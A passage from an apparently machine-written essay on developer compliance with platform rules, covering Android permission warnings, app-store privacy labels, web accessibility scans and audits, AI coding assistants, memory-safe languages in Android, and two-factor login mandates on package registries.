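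A developer who depends on the store's search results could easily read the remark about visibility as a threat, because Google decides which apps appear there. Peddinti and colleagues didn't compare different wordings, so it isn't clear how many developers would have responded without the remark.

### How much of the 59 percent was due to the warning?

By February 2019, Google had issued warnings about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. The developers of 11,289 of these apps, or 59 percent, then removed at least one permission. But they removed only 5,725 of the permissions Google had warned them about, or 20 percent, along with 45,866 that Google hadn't mentioned.

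The 59 percent includes apps whose developers didn't do what the warning suggested. At most 30 percent of the warned apps lost a permission that Google had questioned, and that assumes the 5,725 permissions all came from different apps. In at least 5,564 apps, about half of those counted as responding, the developer removed only other permissions. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning led developers to reconsider all of an app's permissions. Some probably did, but others may just have been doing routine cleanup.

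Responses also varied by permission. Of the requests Google had warned about, developers removed 65 percent of those for the list of accounts on the phone, but only 7 percent of those for the camera. An app that requests the camera probably has a feature that uses it. Some of the other permissions were already obsolete in newer versions of Android, so developers lost little by removing them.

Google also counted removals in two groups of apps whose developers saw no warning.

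| Apps | Number of apps | Removed a permission | Average removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, not warned | about 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions, not warned | over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

Compared with ordinary apps, the warned apps were 50 percentage points more likely to lose a permission. Compared with apps that had equally unusual permissions, they were only 14 points more likely. The 14-point figure is much the better estimate, because apps with odd permissions have more to remove in the first place. It implies that the warning changed the outcome for about 2,700 apps, and that roughly three quarters of the 11,289 would have lost a permission anyway. (Peddinti and colleagues call the gain a 31 percent boost, which is the 14 points as a share of the 45.)

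With this many apps, chance could account for only about one point of the difference. A bigger problem is that Google didn't choose at random who saw the warning. It appeared in a test report that the unwarned developers didn't receive. Developers who have their apps tested before release may be more careful or release updates more often, and removing a permission requires an update. If so, they would have removed more permissions even without a warning, and the true effect is smaller than 14 points. It could also be larger, because Google's blog post announcing the warning may have prompted some unwarned developers to act. Google could have resolved this uncertainty by withholding the warning from a random tenth of the developers.

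*Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (Peddinti, Taft and colleagues, 2020), a later post on Google's security blog, reported that nearly 60 percent of warned apps had removed permissions. It didn't mention the comparison figure of 45 percent.

### Other apps and slow removals

Some developers who got a warning later removed permissions from their other apps too. Of the 15,645 developers concerned, 3,758 removed 60,993 permissions from 18,997 apps that had no warning, more than the total removed from the warned apps. There was no comparison group for these removals, and developers with several apps would have dropped some of the permissions anyway, so 60,993 is an upper limit on the warning's effect on unwarned apps.

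Developers often took months to remove a permission that Google had warned them about. Only 5 percent of these removals came within a day of the warning, and half came within three months. A quarter were in the next version of the app, and 70 percent took fewer than ten versions. Peddinti and colleagues point out that many developers have several versions lined up for release, so a fix may have to wait until those are out.

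### Putting off Android 6.0

Google gave developers much more time to adapt to a bigger change. In earlier versions of Android, users accepted all of an app's permissions when they downloaded it. Android 6.0, released in late 2015, required apps to ask for each sensitive permission while running, and users could refuse. But this applied only to apps that developers had upgraded to Android 6.0, and they had three years to upgrade. Until they did, their apps kept blanket access, even on new phones. Apple had allowed no such delay when it made a similar change in 2012.

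Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied which apps upgraded late. They installed about 13,600 of the most popular apps on simulated phones, updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018, and recorded when each one moved to Android 6.0. They classed a permission as essential if more than 75 percent of similar apps requested it, as navigation apps do with GPS. This test is far stricter than Google's. They would class a permission that half of all navigation apps request as non-essential, but Google would never have sent a warning about it.

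Apps with many non-essential permissions tended to upgrade later, while the number of essential permissions made no difference. The apps that delayed had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which put no new limits on their access to data. Mayya and Viswanathan conclude that developers delayed strategically.

Developers may instead have delayed upgrading apps with many permissions because those apps take more work to upgrade. The developer has to decide what the app should do if a user refuses any of the permissions. This could also explain why there was no delay with Android 5. But essential permissions need the same work, and they weren't associated with delay. In the later, published version of *Delaying Informed Consent*, developers were also more likely to delay upgrading apps that showed adverts, which is consistent with wanting to keep collecting data.

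Apps that delayed the upgrade lost a significant number of downloads and received lower ratings, and regular updates without the upgrade only partly made up for this. NYU Stern's online summary, *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, gives two reasons for the losses: the Play store made these apps less visible, and users increasingly noticed that they couldn't refuse permissions. The summary also recommends that platforms make sure developers know about such penalties, since developers who don't know that waiting reduces downloads have no reason to hurry.

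After upgrading, apps cut their non-essential permissions by about 6 percent relative to similar apps that hadn't upgraded. That is roughly one permission for every six apps, so the main benefit to users was probably being able to refuse permissions. The three-year window closed in 2018, while Google was counting removals after its warnings. Late upgrades may be one reason so many unwarned developers removed permissions.

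Together, the two studies suggest that developers comply fairly readily when a permission is left over from an old feature or came with a library, but wait when the access earns them money and the rules allow it. A warning can remind developers about a forgotten permission, but is unlikely to persuade those whose income depends on the data. Google went beyond warnings for call logs and text messages, announcing tighter limits in October 2018 on apps' ability to request access.

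### Labels that developers fill in themselves

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a form about the data their app collects, and Google has required one since 2022. The store displays the answers on the app's page as a "privacy label", an idea borrowed from nutrition labels on food. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and the developer or a partner can access it for an extended period. Apple publishes the developer's answers immediately, without verifying them first.

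Many privacy labels are wrong. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent with their labels. The labels of 3,423 apps (67 percent) didn't match, and nearly all of these labels left out some data the app collected. The share for the whole store is probably lower, because the researchers picked apps that used sensitive phone functions or whose labels contradicted their privacy policies. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study in which 81 percent of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their data practices. In an earlier study by Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), reported in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, none of the 20 most downloaded apps had a correct label.

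Labels for the same app in the two stores also frequently disagree, according to research summarised in *Disclosure Divergence* (2026). In tests of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, *AVP-Inspect* (2026) found that 63 percent of label violations involved a type of data that the developer hadn't declared at all.

### Why the labels are wrong

In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in Apple's privacy label form for their own apps. Nine made errors. The most common error, made by eight developers, was to think that data is "linked" to a user only if it identifies the user by itself. Under Apple's definition, even the date of a user's last login is linked if the developer stores it next to the user's phone number. Eight of the apps already had a label in the store, and the developers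 of six of those produced a different label during the study.

Six of the developers forgot about data that third-party code collects, and other researchers keep finding the same problem. Khedkar and colleagues analysed 172 online discussions about Google's form, and 65 were mainly about third-party libraries. Guidance from the libraries' makers may not help. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of these companies' guides on what to declare, and 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. The analytics company Flurry collected precise locations from 76 of the tested apps, but its guide didn't list location as data to declare. In the Vision Pro tests, developers' own code contradicted a label far less often than third-party code did, which suggests that many developers don't know what the libraries do.

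Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers, and 15 said they didn't sort their app's data into Google's categories at all. Some of the 15 believed their app collected no data.

Developers also have a motive to understate how much data they collect. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, estimate that the average iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by 14 percent after its label appeared, compared with its Android version, which had no label yet. Li and colleagues looked only at honest mistakes, and interviews can't show how many developers lie on the form, because those who do are unlikely to volunteer for a study or admit it.

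Filling in privacy labels has led a few developers to collect less data. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues replaced Google's analytics library with a simpler one to make the label easier to fill in. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) quotes another developer who removed analytics and advertising libraries and then updated the label. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are.

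### What the stores check

Developers take the threat of rejection by an app store seriously. Tahaei and colleagues cite research by Alomar and Egelman in which developers of children's apps often tried to satisfy the stores' requirements rather than the law. An iPhone developer said they keep their app's privacy label up to date because "we don't want to get sued or rejected on app review".

That developer was answering a survey in *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which also tracked Apple's labels for four years. Apple didn't require a label on an existing app until its developer released a new version. In a 2021 study that the paper cites, only 2.7 percent of developers added one voluntarily. But almost every developer who maintains an app eventually releases a new version, and the share of apps with a label rose from 42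 percent in July 2021 to 86 percent in November 2025.

Apple has been much less successful at getting developers to revise their labels. Among 926,240 apps, fewer than 6 percent changed their label between July 2021 and October 2024, and most of those did so only once, though a label may not need revising if the app hasn't changed. But the developers of 14,056 apps started with "Data Not Collected" and later switched to a label listing some collection, and Alsahdi and colleagues suspect that many developers choose "Data Not Collected" when they aren't sure. Most of the 19 developers they interviewed had no formal way of checking their label. One said that after Apple approves it, "we just assume it's good to go". Alsahdi and colleagues couldn't establish whether Apple checks labels for accuracy.

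Pressure from Apple seems to lead developers to change their privacy labels. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the share of apps that had ever changed their labels rose from 2.9 to 5.2 percent. During those months, Apple announced "privacy manifests", files in which the makers of apps and third-party code declare the data their software collects. The timing is consistent with Apple's pressure causing the increase, though there is no comparison group.

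It is less clear that the changes made labels more accurate. Alsahdi and colleagues examined all the label changes up to October 2024 and found that 11,596 apps moved closer to their own privacy policies in the broad kinds of data use they declared, while 9,942 moved further away. For the detailed categories of data, slightly more apps moved away than closer. But privacy policies are a poor measure of accuracy, because some developers use one policy for all their apps or let it go out of date.

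Google checks more than Apple appears to. It reviews every form before approving an app and also looks at the data apps send. Developers have posted its error messages online, including "we detected user data transmitted off device that you have not disclosed". Google rejected one developer's app because the form didn't mention that Google Maps, which the app used, collects the user's location. Eight of the 41 developers surveyed by Khedkar and colleagues described rejections or threats of removal.

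These accounts show that Google enforces the rule at least sometimes, but they come from developers Google caught, so they don't show how many inaccurate forms get through. In the online discussions, developers most often blamed a rejection on a mismatch between the form and the app's privacy policy. A developer can fix that by editing either text, without changing what the app collects. Getting the form to match the app is harder. One developer used an automatic tool to make sure the form listed everything the app collected, but Google rejected it again for undeclared data.

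## Web accessibility rules and a million home pages

Nobody has to approve a website before it goes online. An app store can reject an app, but a website's owner can publish a page that blind visitors can't use, and may never hear about it. But anyone can inspect the page's code, so researchers can check huge numbers of websites for accessibility failures.

### What the guidelines ask for

Most accessibility laws refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable rules from the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body. Laws usually require the lower two of the three levels, A and AA, which contain 55 rules in the current version. Automatic scans find low-contrast text and missing image descriptions on more pages than any other failures.

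WCAG calculates contrast from the luminance of the text and of its background, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

contrast = (lighter luminance + 0.05) / (darker luminance + 0.05)

Black text on white has a contrast ratio of 1.05/0.05, or 21. Level AA requires at least 4.5 for normal text and 3 for large text. The light grey #999999 has a luminance of about 0.32, so its ratio on white is 1.05/0.37, or about 2.8, which fails at either size. An engineer can fix this by changing one colour value, but a designer may have chosen the grey and want to keep it.

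Every image that conveys information also needs alt text, a description for screen-reading software. If an image is a link and has no description, a blind visitor may not be able to tell where the link goes. If an image is only decoration, the engineer should set the description to blank so that the software skips the image.

### The laws and their deadlines

Like the GDPR, accessibility laws apply to a very wide range of organisations, but their technical standard leaves engineers much less to interpret. A 2016 EU directive requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes how the European Accessibility Act of 2019 extended such duties to private businesses, including online shops. The Act's requirements took effect on 28 June 2025.

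Enforcement has started slowly. Taylor Wessing's *The EAA takes shape* (2026) describes it as "gradual but real" and says the pressure often comes from associations and competitors. According to Level Access' *EAA compliance in 2026* (2026), Czech regulators have issued the first publicly reported fines, and a court has made an order against the retailer Carrefour. Deque's *Early signs of EAA enforcement across Europe* reports that Sweden's regulator has begun inspecting online shops. Level Access and Deque both sell accessibility services, so they have an interest in making enforcement sound serious, but even their accounts contain few penalties.

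In the United States, the Department of Justice adopted a rule in April 2024 requiring state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. Governments serving 50,000 or more people had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it. CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments* (2026) gives the new dates as 26 April 2027 for the larger governments and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts. Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* (2026) notes that nothing else in the rule changed, but the department plans to review the requirements further.

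### Did the web get worse?

Since 2019, WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has run an automatic checker called WAVE on the home pages of a million popular websites each year. WebAIM (2019) found at least one WCAG failure on 97.8 percent of the pages. That share fell to 94.8 percent in WebAIM (2025) and rose to 95.9 percent a year later. WebAIM (2026) concluded that the web had become less accessible over the year.

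| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a detected failure | 97.8% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Errors per page | 59.6 | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page | 782 | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

An element is any building block of a page, such as a heading, a link or an image. The number of elements per page grew 14.3 percent between 2025, when WebAIM counted 1,257, and 2026. *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (Priority Pixels, 2026) and *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) both give the one-year growth as 22.5 percent, but that is the growth since 2024.

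Errors rose by 10 percent in the same year, more slowly than the number of elements. The average home page had about five more errors than the year before, but errors per element fell slightly, from 51/1,257 (4.1 percent) to 56.1/1,437 (3.9 percent).

WebAIM distrusts this rate because many elements are invisible containers that can hardly have errors, so adding more of them improves the rate without helping anyone. The share of images without a description avoids that problem, and it fell from 33.6 percent in 2019 to 18.5 percent in 2025. But the average page grew from 37 images to 59, so the number without a description only fell from about 12 to 11. The share of form fields without a proper label also fell, from 59 to 34 percent, partly because the later scan accepted one more way of labelling, but the number of unlabelled fields per page stayed at about two. Engineers now follow WCAG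 considerably more often than in 2019, but disabled visitors have gained little because pages keep growing.

The share of pages with a failure is a poor measure of change because one error is enough to fail a page. If one element in 500 had an error and the errors were scattered at random, 94 percent of pages with 1,437 elements would fail. Real errors are more concentrated. In 2025, a third of home pages had ten errors or fewer, and WebAIM noted that the good pages had been getting better while the bad ones got worse.

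The latest rise in the share of failing pages, 1.1 points, is too large to be explained by chance, which would move the figure by less than a tenth of a point in a sample of a million pages. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, suggests instead that a statistician would probably call the rise normal variation. It could still come from changes in the test or the list of sites. WebAIM (2024) acknowledged that a new sample and wider contrast testing might explain some of the 13.6 percent increase in errors in 2024.

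### The same six errors

Six kinds of error made up 96 percent of all errors WAVE detected in 2026, as they did in 2025. The table gives the share of home pages with each.

| Error | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 85.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Image without a description | 68.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form field without a label | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Link without text | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
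| Button without text | 25.0% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Page language not stated | 33.1% | 15.8% | 13.5% |

The biggest improvement is in stating the page's language, which screen readers need to pronounce the text correctly. An engineer can usually set the language once in a site's template, but contrast can go wrong whenever somebody adds a banner or changes a colour.

Low-contrast text also accounts for most of the latest setback. The average page had 29.6 pieces of it in 2025 and 34 in 2026, a rise of 4.4 out of a total rise of 5.1 errors. All other errors rose from about 21 to 22 per page. A fashion for pale text could have caused the increase in low-contrast text without engineers becoming any more careless.

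### What automatic tests miss

WebAIM estimated in 2019 that software can detect about 25 percent of possible WCAG failures. HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a separate scan of the web, cites a comparison in which each of several popular tools found fewer than half of the errors.

British government auditors use an automatic checker too, but they then move through each page with the keyboard and enlarge it to four times its normal size. On 76 percent of the public sector sites they checked this way from 2022 to 2024, they found places where nothing showed which link or button the keyboard had selected. On 64 percent, they couldn't operate some part of the page by keyboard. Neither problem is among WebAIM's six, although people who can't use a mouse may be unable to get past them.

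Automatic checkers are also easy to satisfy with bad work. WAVE doesn't count an image description as missing if it consists of the word "image" or a file name. In 2025, 13.4 percent of descriptions were of this kind or merely repeated nearby text, down from 16.8 percent in 2019. That decline suggests that the fall in missing descriptions isn't just the result of engineers adding junk to pass the checks.

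### Why easy failures persist

Many developers have never learned the rules. For *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people, mostly students, for a programming study. Ten had worked in industry for several years, but 14 of the 16 weren't familiar with WCAG.

Some developers try to make their pages accessible but make mistakes. ARIA is a set of code labels that tell screen readers what a custom-built component is, for example that a box is a menu. In 2025, 35 percent of menus built with ARIA created barriers because developers had left out other code that such menus need. In 2026, home pages with ARIA averaged 59 errors, compared with 42 on pages without it, though pages with ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA may not be the cause.

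The reasons developers give for not making sites accessible have hardly changed in two decades. Mowar and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which webmasters said they would like to make their sites accessible but found the guidelines confusing and lacked time, training, good tools, and support from managers and clients. A 2020 survey of 77 technology professionals had very similar results.

Several of these complaints are about priorities. In *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (2026), ten app developers explained why they added no accessibility features. Four said that nobody had required it, and three said that they lacked experience. Others put the app's core functions first. One wanted the app to earn "a stable income" before adding such features. Ten people are too few to rank the reasons, but the four who mentioned the missing requirement resemble the Bonn freelancers, who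 thought the client should have asked for secure password storage.

Responsibility is often unclear even when a company employs specialists. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of accessibility staff working on AI products, takes its title from a remark about this. Other companies' code adds to the confusion. British auditors often traced failures to cookie notices and to online forms from outside suppliers. Pages with Google's AdSense adverts averaged 65.5 errors in 2025, compared with 51 for all pages. As with privacy labels, an engineer may write a page that follows the rules and then add a component that breaks them.

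### Inspection followed by retesting

The best evidence of improvement comes from the British government. Since 2020 it has tested public bodies' websites, sent each body a list of faults, and usually allowed 12 weeks for repairs before retesting those faults. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,203 websites and 21 apps. Auditors found 29,787 faults, and the organisations fixed 16,482 of them, or 55 percent.

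That figure probably understates how well organisations responded. In the shorter type of test, which covered most of the sites, auditors found 26,171 faults but couldn't recheck 8,596, because the page had gone or the organisation hadn't replied. Of the 17,575 they did recheck, organisations had fixed 79 percent. But that percentage overstates the response, since it leaves out the organisations that ignored the report.

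Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the old faults on their nightly list, and Google's fixed 16 percent during a week set aside for the purpose. The faults on public websites were old too, but British organisations had a legal duty to fix them and knew somebody would check the sites again. Auditors had also checked the reports by hand, so organisations had fewer false alarms to sort through.

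A single report with a deadline wasn't enough for most sites. After 12 weeks, only about a third of those in the shorter tests had fixed their faults or had a short-term plan to do so. Auditors kept writing to the rest, and the share eventually reached 70 percent. The equivalent share in the first round of monitoring, described in the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* (2021), was 59 percent. The Government Digital Service attributes part of the increase between rounds to spending more time on correspondence.

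The Equality and Human Rights Commission backs up the auditors and can take legal action. From 2022 to 2024, it wrote to 93 bodies in England and Wales with unresolved problems. Sixty-six complied without further enforcement, and the other cases were still open.

The improvement may not last. Auditors tested 47 sites in two rounds and found that faults per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0, although testing methods had changed in between. But the number of sites with an acceptable result was 23 at the end of both rounds, because six sites had improved enough to pass and six that had passed before no longer did. The auditors say that organisations can lose their knowledge of the rules when staff leave.

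There was also no comparison group, so some sites may have improved simply because their owners redesigned them. Because the auditors draw most sites from lists in random order, they could fairly compare the retested sites with similar sites being tested for the first time in the same months.

Public bodies must also publish a statement listing their site's known accessibility problems. In the first round, 90 percent of sites had a statement, but only 7 percent had one that included everything the law requires. Some organisations had copied the government's sample text without adding their own details. After the auditors sent reports and reminders, 80 percent had a complete statement.

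Luxembourg's government also repeatedly audits public websites. According to the national accessibility portal's *2025* (2026), average compliance was 44 percent in 2021, 61 percent in 2024 and 66 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from only 16 sites.

### Laws and lawsuits without inspection

US government and university websites are a rough test of whether legal pressure works without regular inspection. Federal law has long required both kinds of institution to accommodate disabled people. From 2019 to 2025, errors on the average home page fell by 14 percent. They fell by 36 percent on ".gov" home pages, from 30.5 to 19.6, and by the same percentage on ".edu" home pages. The Institute for Disability's *Web Accessibility Research* also reports a large improvement in higher education between 2012 and 2022. The law may be the reason, but public institutions' sites also carry fewer adverts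 and have no products to sell, and WebAIM's list of sites changed between the two scans.

Private companies in the United States face enforcement mostly through lawsuits. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted 3,117 federal cases over website accessibility in 2025, up 27 percent from 2024, according to SQ Magazine's *Web Design Statistics* (2026). Even if every case had concerned a different site among WebAIM's million, only 0.3 percent of those sites would have been sued that year. A company that knows these odds may decide to put off making its site accessible.

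Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) discusses WebAIM's latest results alongside the European Accessibility Act. But WebAIM scanned the sites in February 2026, only eight months after the Act took effect, and most of the million sites are outside the EU. To measure the law's effect, researchers would have to compare European online shops with similar ones elsewhere, as they did when studying trackers after the GDPR.

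### AI assistants

WebAIM suspects that AI-assisted programming contributed to the rise in errors in 2026. *Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) gives some reason for doubt. Suh and Malek took code from ten real web projects, had an AI model summarise each piece, and had a separate copy of the model rewrite the code from the summary. The instructions didn't mention accessibility. The AI versions often had fewer errors than the human ones, especially in colour contrast, which accounted for most of the 2026 rise, but they were worse at ARIA. However, the summaries may have carried over some of the original developers' good decisions, and AI could still add errors to the web by making it easier to build bigger pages.

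Other results are less favourable. Suh and Malek cite a study in which 88 developers had ChatGPT create websites, and 84 percent of the sites had accessibility problems. ChatGPT could fix about 70 percent of the violations when asked. Ahmed (2025) also found in *From Code to Compliance* that ChatGPT handled accessibility well when asked but often neglected it by default. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better without being asked.

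In the experiment by Mowar and colleagues, each of the 16 participants worked on one website with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and on another without it. The tasks came from the websites of BBC News and the software project Kubernetes. One task was to build a sign-up form. Such a form needs labels that a screen reader can find, but the instructions didn't mention this. Participants believed the study was about how usable AI assistants are. None asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two who knew the accessibility guidelines. Using Copilot made no significant difference to how accessible their code was.

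Copilot's suggested code sometimes included a field for an image description, with an instruction to fill it in. Participants pasted the code and left the description blank. Automatic checkers didn't report the blank descriptions, because a blank one is correct for a decorative image.

Mowar and colleagues then built CodeA11y, an assistant that tries to make code accessible even when the developer doesn't ask. It has a standing instruction to assume that the developer doesn't know the guidelines and to write code that meets them. It also passes on relevant errors from an automatic checker, much as Infer does during code review, and reminds the developer to finish steps such as writing a description. Twenty new participants, again mostly unfamiliar with WCAG, used CodeA11y on one website and Copilot on the other. They were significantly more likely to produce accessible code with CodeA11y.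 Suh and Malek found that asking their models for accessible code brought limited gains, while giving them a checker's error reports to work through brought much larger ones.

Mowar and colleagues tested CodeA11y on the same four tasks whose failures had guided its design, which favored the tool. Developers also had to call it up by name in the chat window, and someone who never thinks about accessibility has little reason to do that outside a study.

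## Secure defaults and blocks that remove the choice

Some companies have stopped relying on reminders and made the unsafe act difficult or impossible, because engineers can't forget a requirement that their tools enforce. Facebook's developers could ignore Infer's nightly warnings, but a block holds up the work until somebody deals with the problem. Google has done this with programming languages in Android, package registries have done it with logins, and GitHub has done it with passwords and keys left in code.

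### Android and memory-safe languages

In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure a program uses only the memory reserved for a given purpose. If a program reserves room for a 20-character name and then copies in 200 characters without checking the length, the extra 180 overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes take control of the program. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, memory-safety faults like this one account for over 60 percent of Android's high severity vulnerabilities, though that figure is now out of date.

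Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent these faults automatically. In Rust, the program with the overlong name either fails to compile or stops when it reaches the mistake. Rust gives engineers about as much control over the machine as C++ does, so Google can use it for the parts of Android where Java and Kotlin aren't suitable.

Google has concentrated on new code and has not rewritten most of the old code. This can work because engineers keep finding and fixing faults in the old code. In a hypothetical system with 100 undiscovered memory faults, engineers fix a quarter of them each year and new C++ code adds 25, so the total stays at 100. If they write all new code in a safe language, nothing replaces the faults they fix, and the total falls to 75 after one year and 24 after five.

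Memory-safety faults made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, and Google's chart shows that the share stayed above 70 percent until 2021. By 2024 it had fallen to 24 percent, according to Google figures reported by ThreatDown. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (ThreatDown; The Hacker News, 2025).

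The fall in the number of these vulnerabilities is better evidence than the fall in their share, because the share also falls when other vulnerabilities increase. If there were 223 in 2019 and they made up 76 percent of the total, there were about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds. If there were just under 50 in 2024 and they made up 24 percent, there were almost 160 of other kinds. The number of other vulnerabilities may have more than doubled, perhaps because people looked harder for them.

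Rust can't explain the whole decline, because most of it had happened by 2022, when Google's Android developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust. Java, Kotlin and Google's heavy spending on static analysis and other defences in the same period may also have contributed.

A direct comparison of the languages is more convincing. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for C and C++ in Android at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. At that rate, Android's 5 million lines of Rust would contain about 5,000, but Google had found only one, which it fixed before release. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it, but even 50 more vulnerabilities would leave its rate about 100 times lower than that of C and C++.

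A stricter language may not slow engineers down. At Google, Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25 percent less time in review. Engineers also undid medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may have chosen Rust for easier projects. The figures also leave out the effort of teaching engineers Rust.

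Rust deliberately lets engineers mark a block of code "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. The one fault was in one of these blocks, in a library for displaying images, but Android's memory allocator, a separate defence, made it impossible to exploit. With the "unsafe" label, which has no equivalent in C++, reviewers at least know which 4 percent to read most carefully.

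### Libraries and commands with safe defaults

A library's designer can make a similar choice for everyone who uses it. The Bonn students neglected Spring's optional password tool, which suggests that offering a safe option isn't enough when engineers aren't thinking about security. Developers in the health app experiment complied most often where they could reuse a permission system already in the app. Neither experiment tested a library that stores passwords securely by default.

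GitHub changed a default of this kind in June 2026. Many projects automatically run tests on changes that outsiders propose. If the tests run an outsider's code with access to the project's passwords, the outsider can steal them. GitHub's standard command for fetching code now refuses to fetch an outsider's code in situations that attackers commonly exploit, unless the engineer opts out. GitHub also added the refusal to older versions of the command, so it can protect projects that never upgrade.

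Safe defaults can break legitimate software. JavaScript packages can contain scripts that run during installation, and attackers use these scripts to spread malware quickly. Version 12 of npm, a tool for installing packages, turns the scripts off by default, but several popular packages need them, so users have to approve those scripts individually. A user who approves everything to get an installation working loses the protection.

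### Compulsory two-factor login

Most programs include packages that other people wrote and published on a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Anyone who takes over a publisher's account can send malware to everybody who installs the package. Two-factor login makes a takeover harder by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app or a physical security key, in addition to the password.

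In 2021, attackers took over a series of npm accounts that lacked two-factor login. GitHub, which owns npm, responded in February 2022 by requiring two-factor login for maintainers of the top 100 packages. It planned to extend the requirement to maintainers of the top 500, and then to those of every package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents (GitHub, *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*). PyPI had offered two-factor login since 2019 and required it of all users from 1 January 2024 (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*).

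Package registries can enforce a two-factor authentication requirement almost completely because they control publishing. By August 2024, over 140,000 PyPI users had enrolled, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). That was only about 16 percent of its roughly 850,000 accounts, but among users who had logged in that year, about 80 percent had enrolled. The others who had logged in couldn't publish or change anything until they enrolled.

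GitHub introduced a similar rule for selected contributors to its own site in 2023, and nearly 95 percent of them enrolled in two-factor authentication. Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54 percent, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). GitHub doesn't give the starting level, but a rise from 40 percent to about 62 percent, for example, would be an increase of that size. GitHub also made enrolment easier during the rollout, so the mandate may not explain the whole increase.

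When PyPI announced in 2022 that it would require two-factor login for the top 1 percent of projects, it offered their maintainers 4,000 free security keys. Some people still decided to distribute their code elsewhere, according to PyPI (2023). Others objected that unpaid volunteers were taking on extra work to protect companies. PyPI replied that individual developers are more vulnerable than companies, which can hire people to check packages and clean up after an attack.

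The amount of support work is less clear. GitHub received a third fewer requests for help with two-factor login after redesigning the process. PyPI handled 2,221 account recoveries in 2025, about six a day, though some of those users may have lost access for other reasons.

Nobody has published good counts of account takeovers before and after the mandates. PyPI said in 2024 that its rule had "drastically reduced" the risk of malware from a takeover, but gave no figures. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because other protections stop many thieves who have only a password. From December 2021, npm emailed a login code to publishers who had no second factor, and PyPI already rejected passwords known to be compromised.

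Attackers have adapted. In March 2024, PyPI users received notices that they had enrolled in two-factor login, but someone else had entered their accounts and set it up. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2024) found no evidence of tampering with packages, but PyPI made everyone who still lacked a second factor verify their email address again.

An attacker can also steal the code from a phone app by setting up a fake login page and immediately entering the publisher's password and code on the real site. Attackers did this to PyPI users through the address pypj.org. A physical key resists this attack because the browser ties the key's response to the real site's address (Python Developer Tooling Handbook). By the end of 2025, just over half of PyPI's active users had a second factor that resists phishing (PyPI, 2025).

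Automated publishing created a bigger gap. Many projects use a program to release new versions, and a program can't tap a security key. So npm let publishers create access tokens, long strings that worked like passwords but didn't require the second factor. In 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to publish malware in the package axios, despite the project's newer security measures, according to VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *How GitHub Is Securing the Software Supply Chain* reports that two waves of attacks had already compromised nearly 500 npm packages in September 2025.

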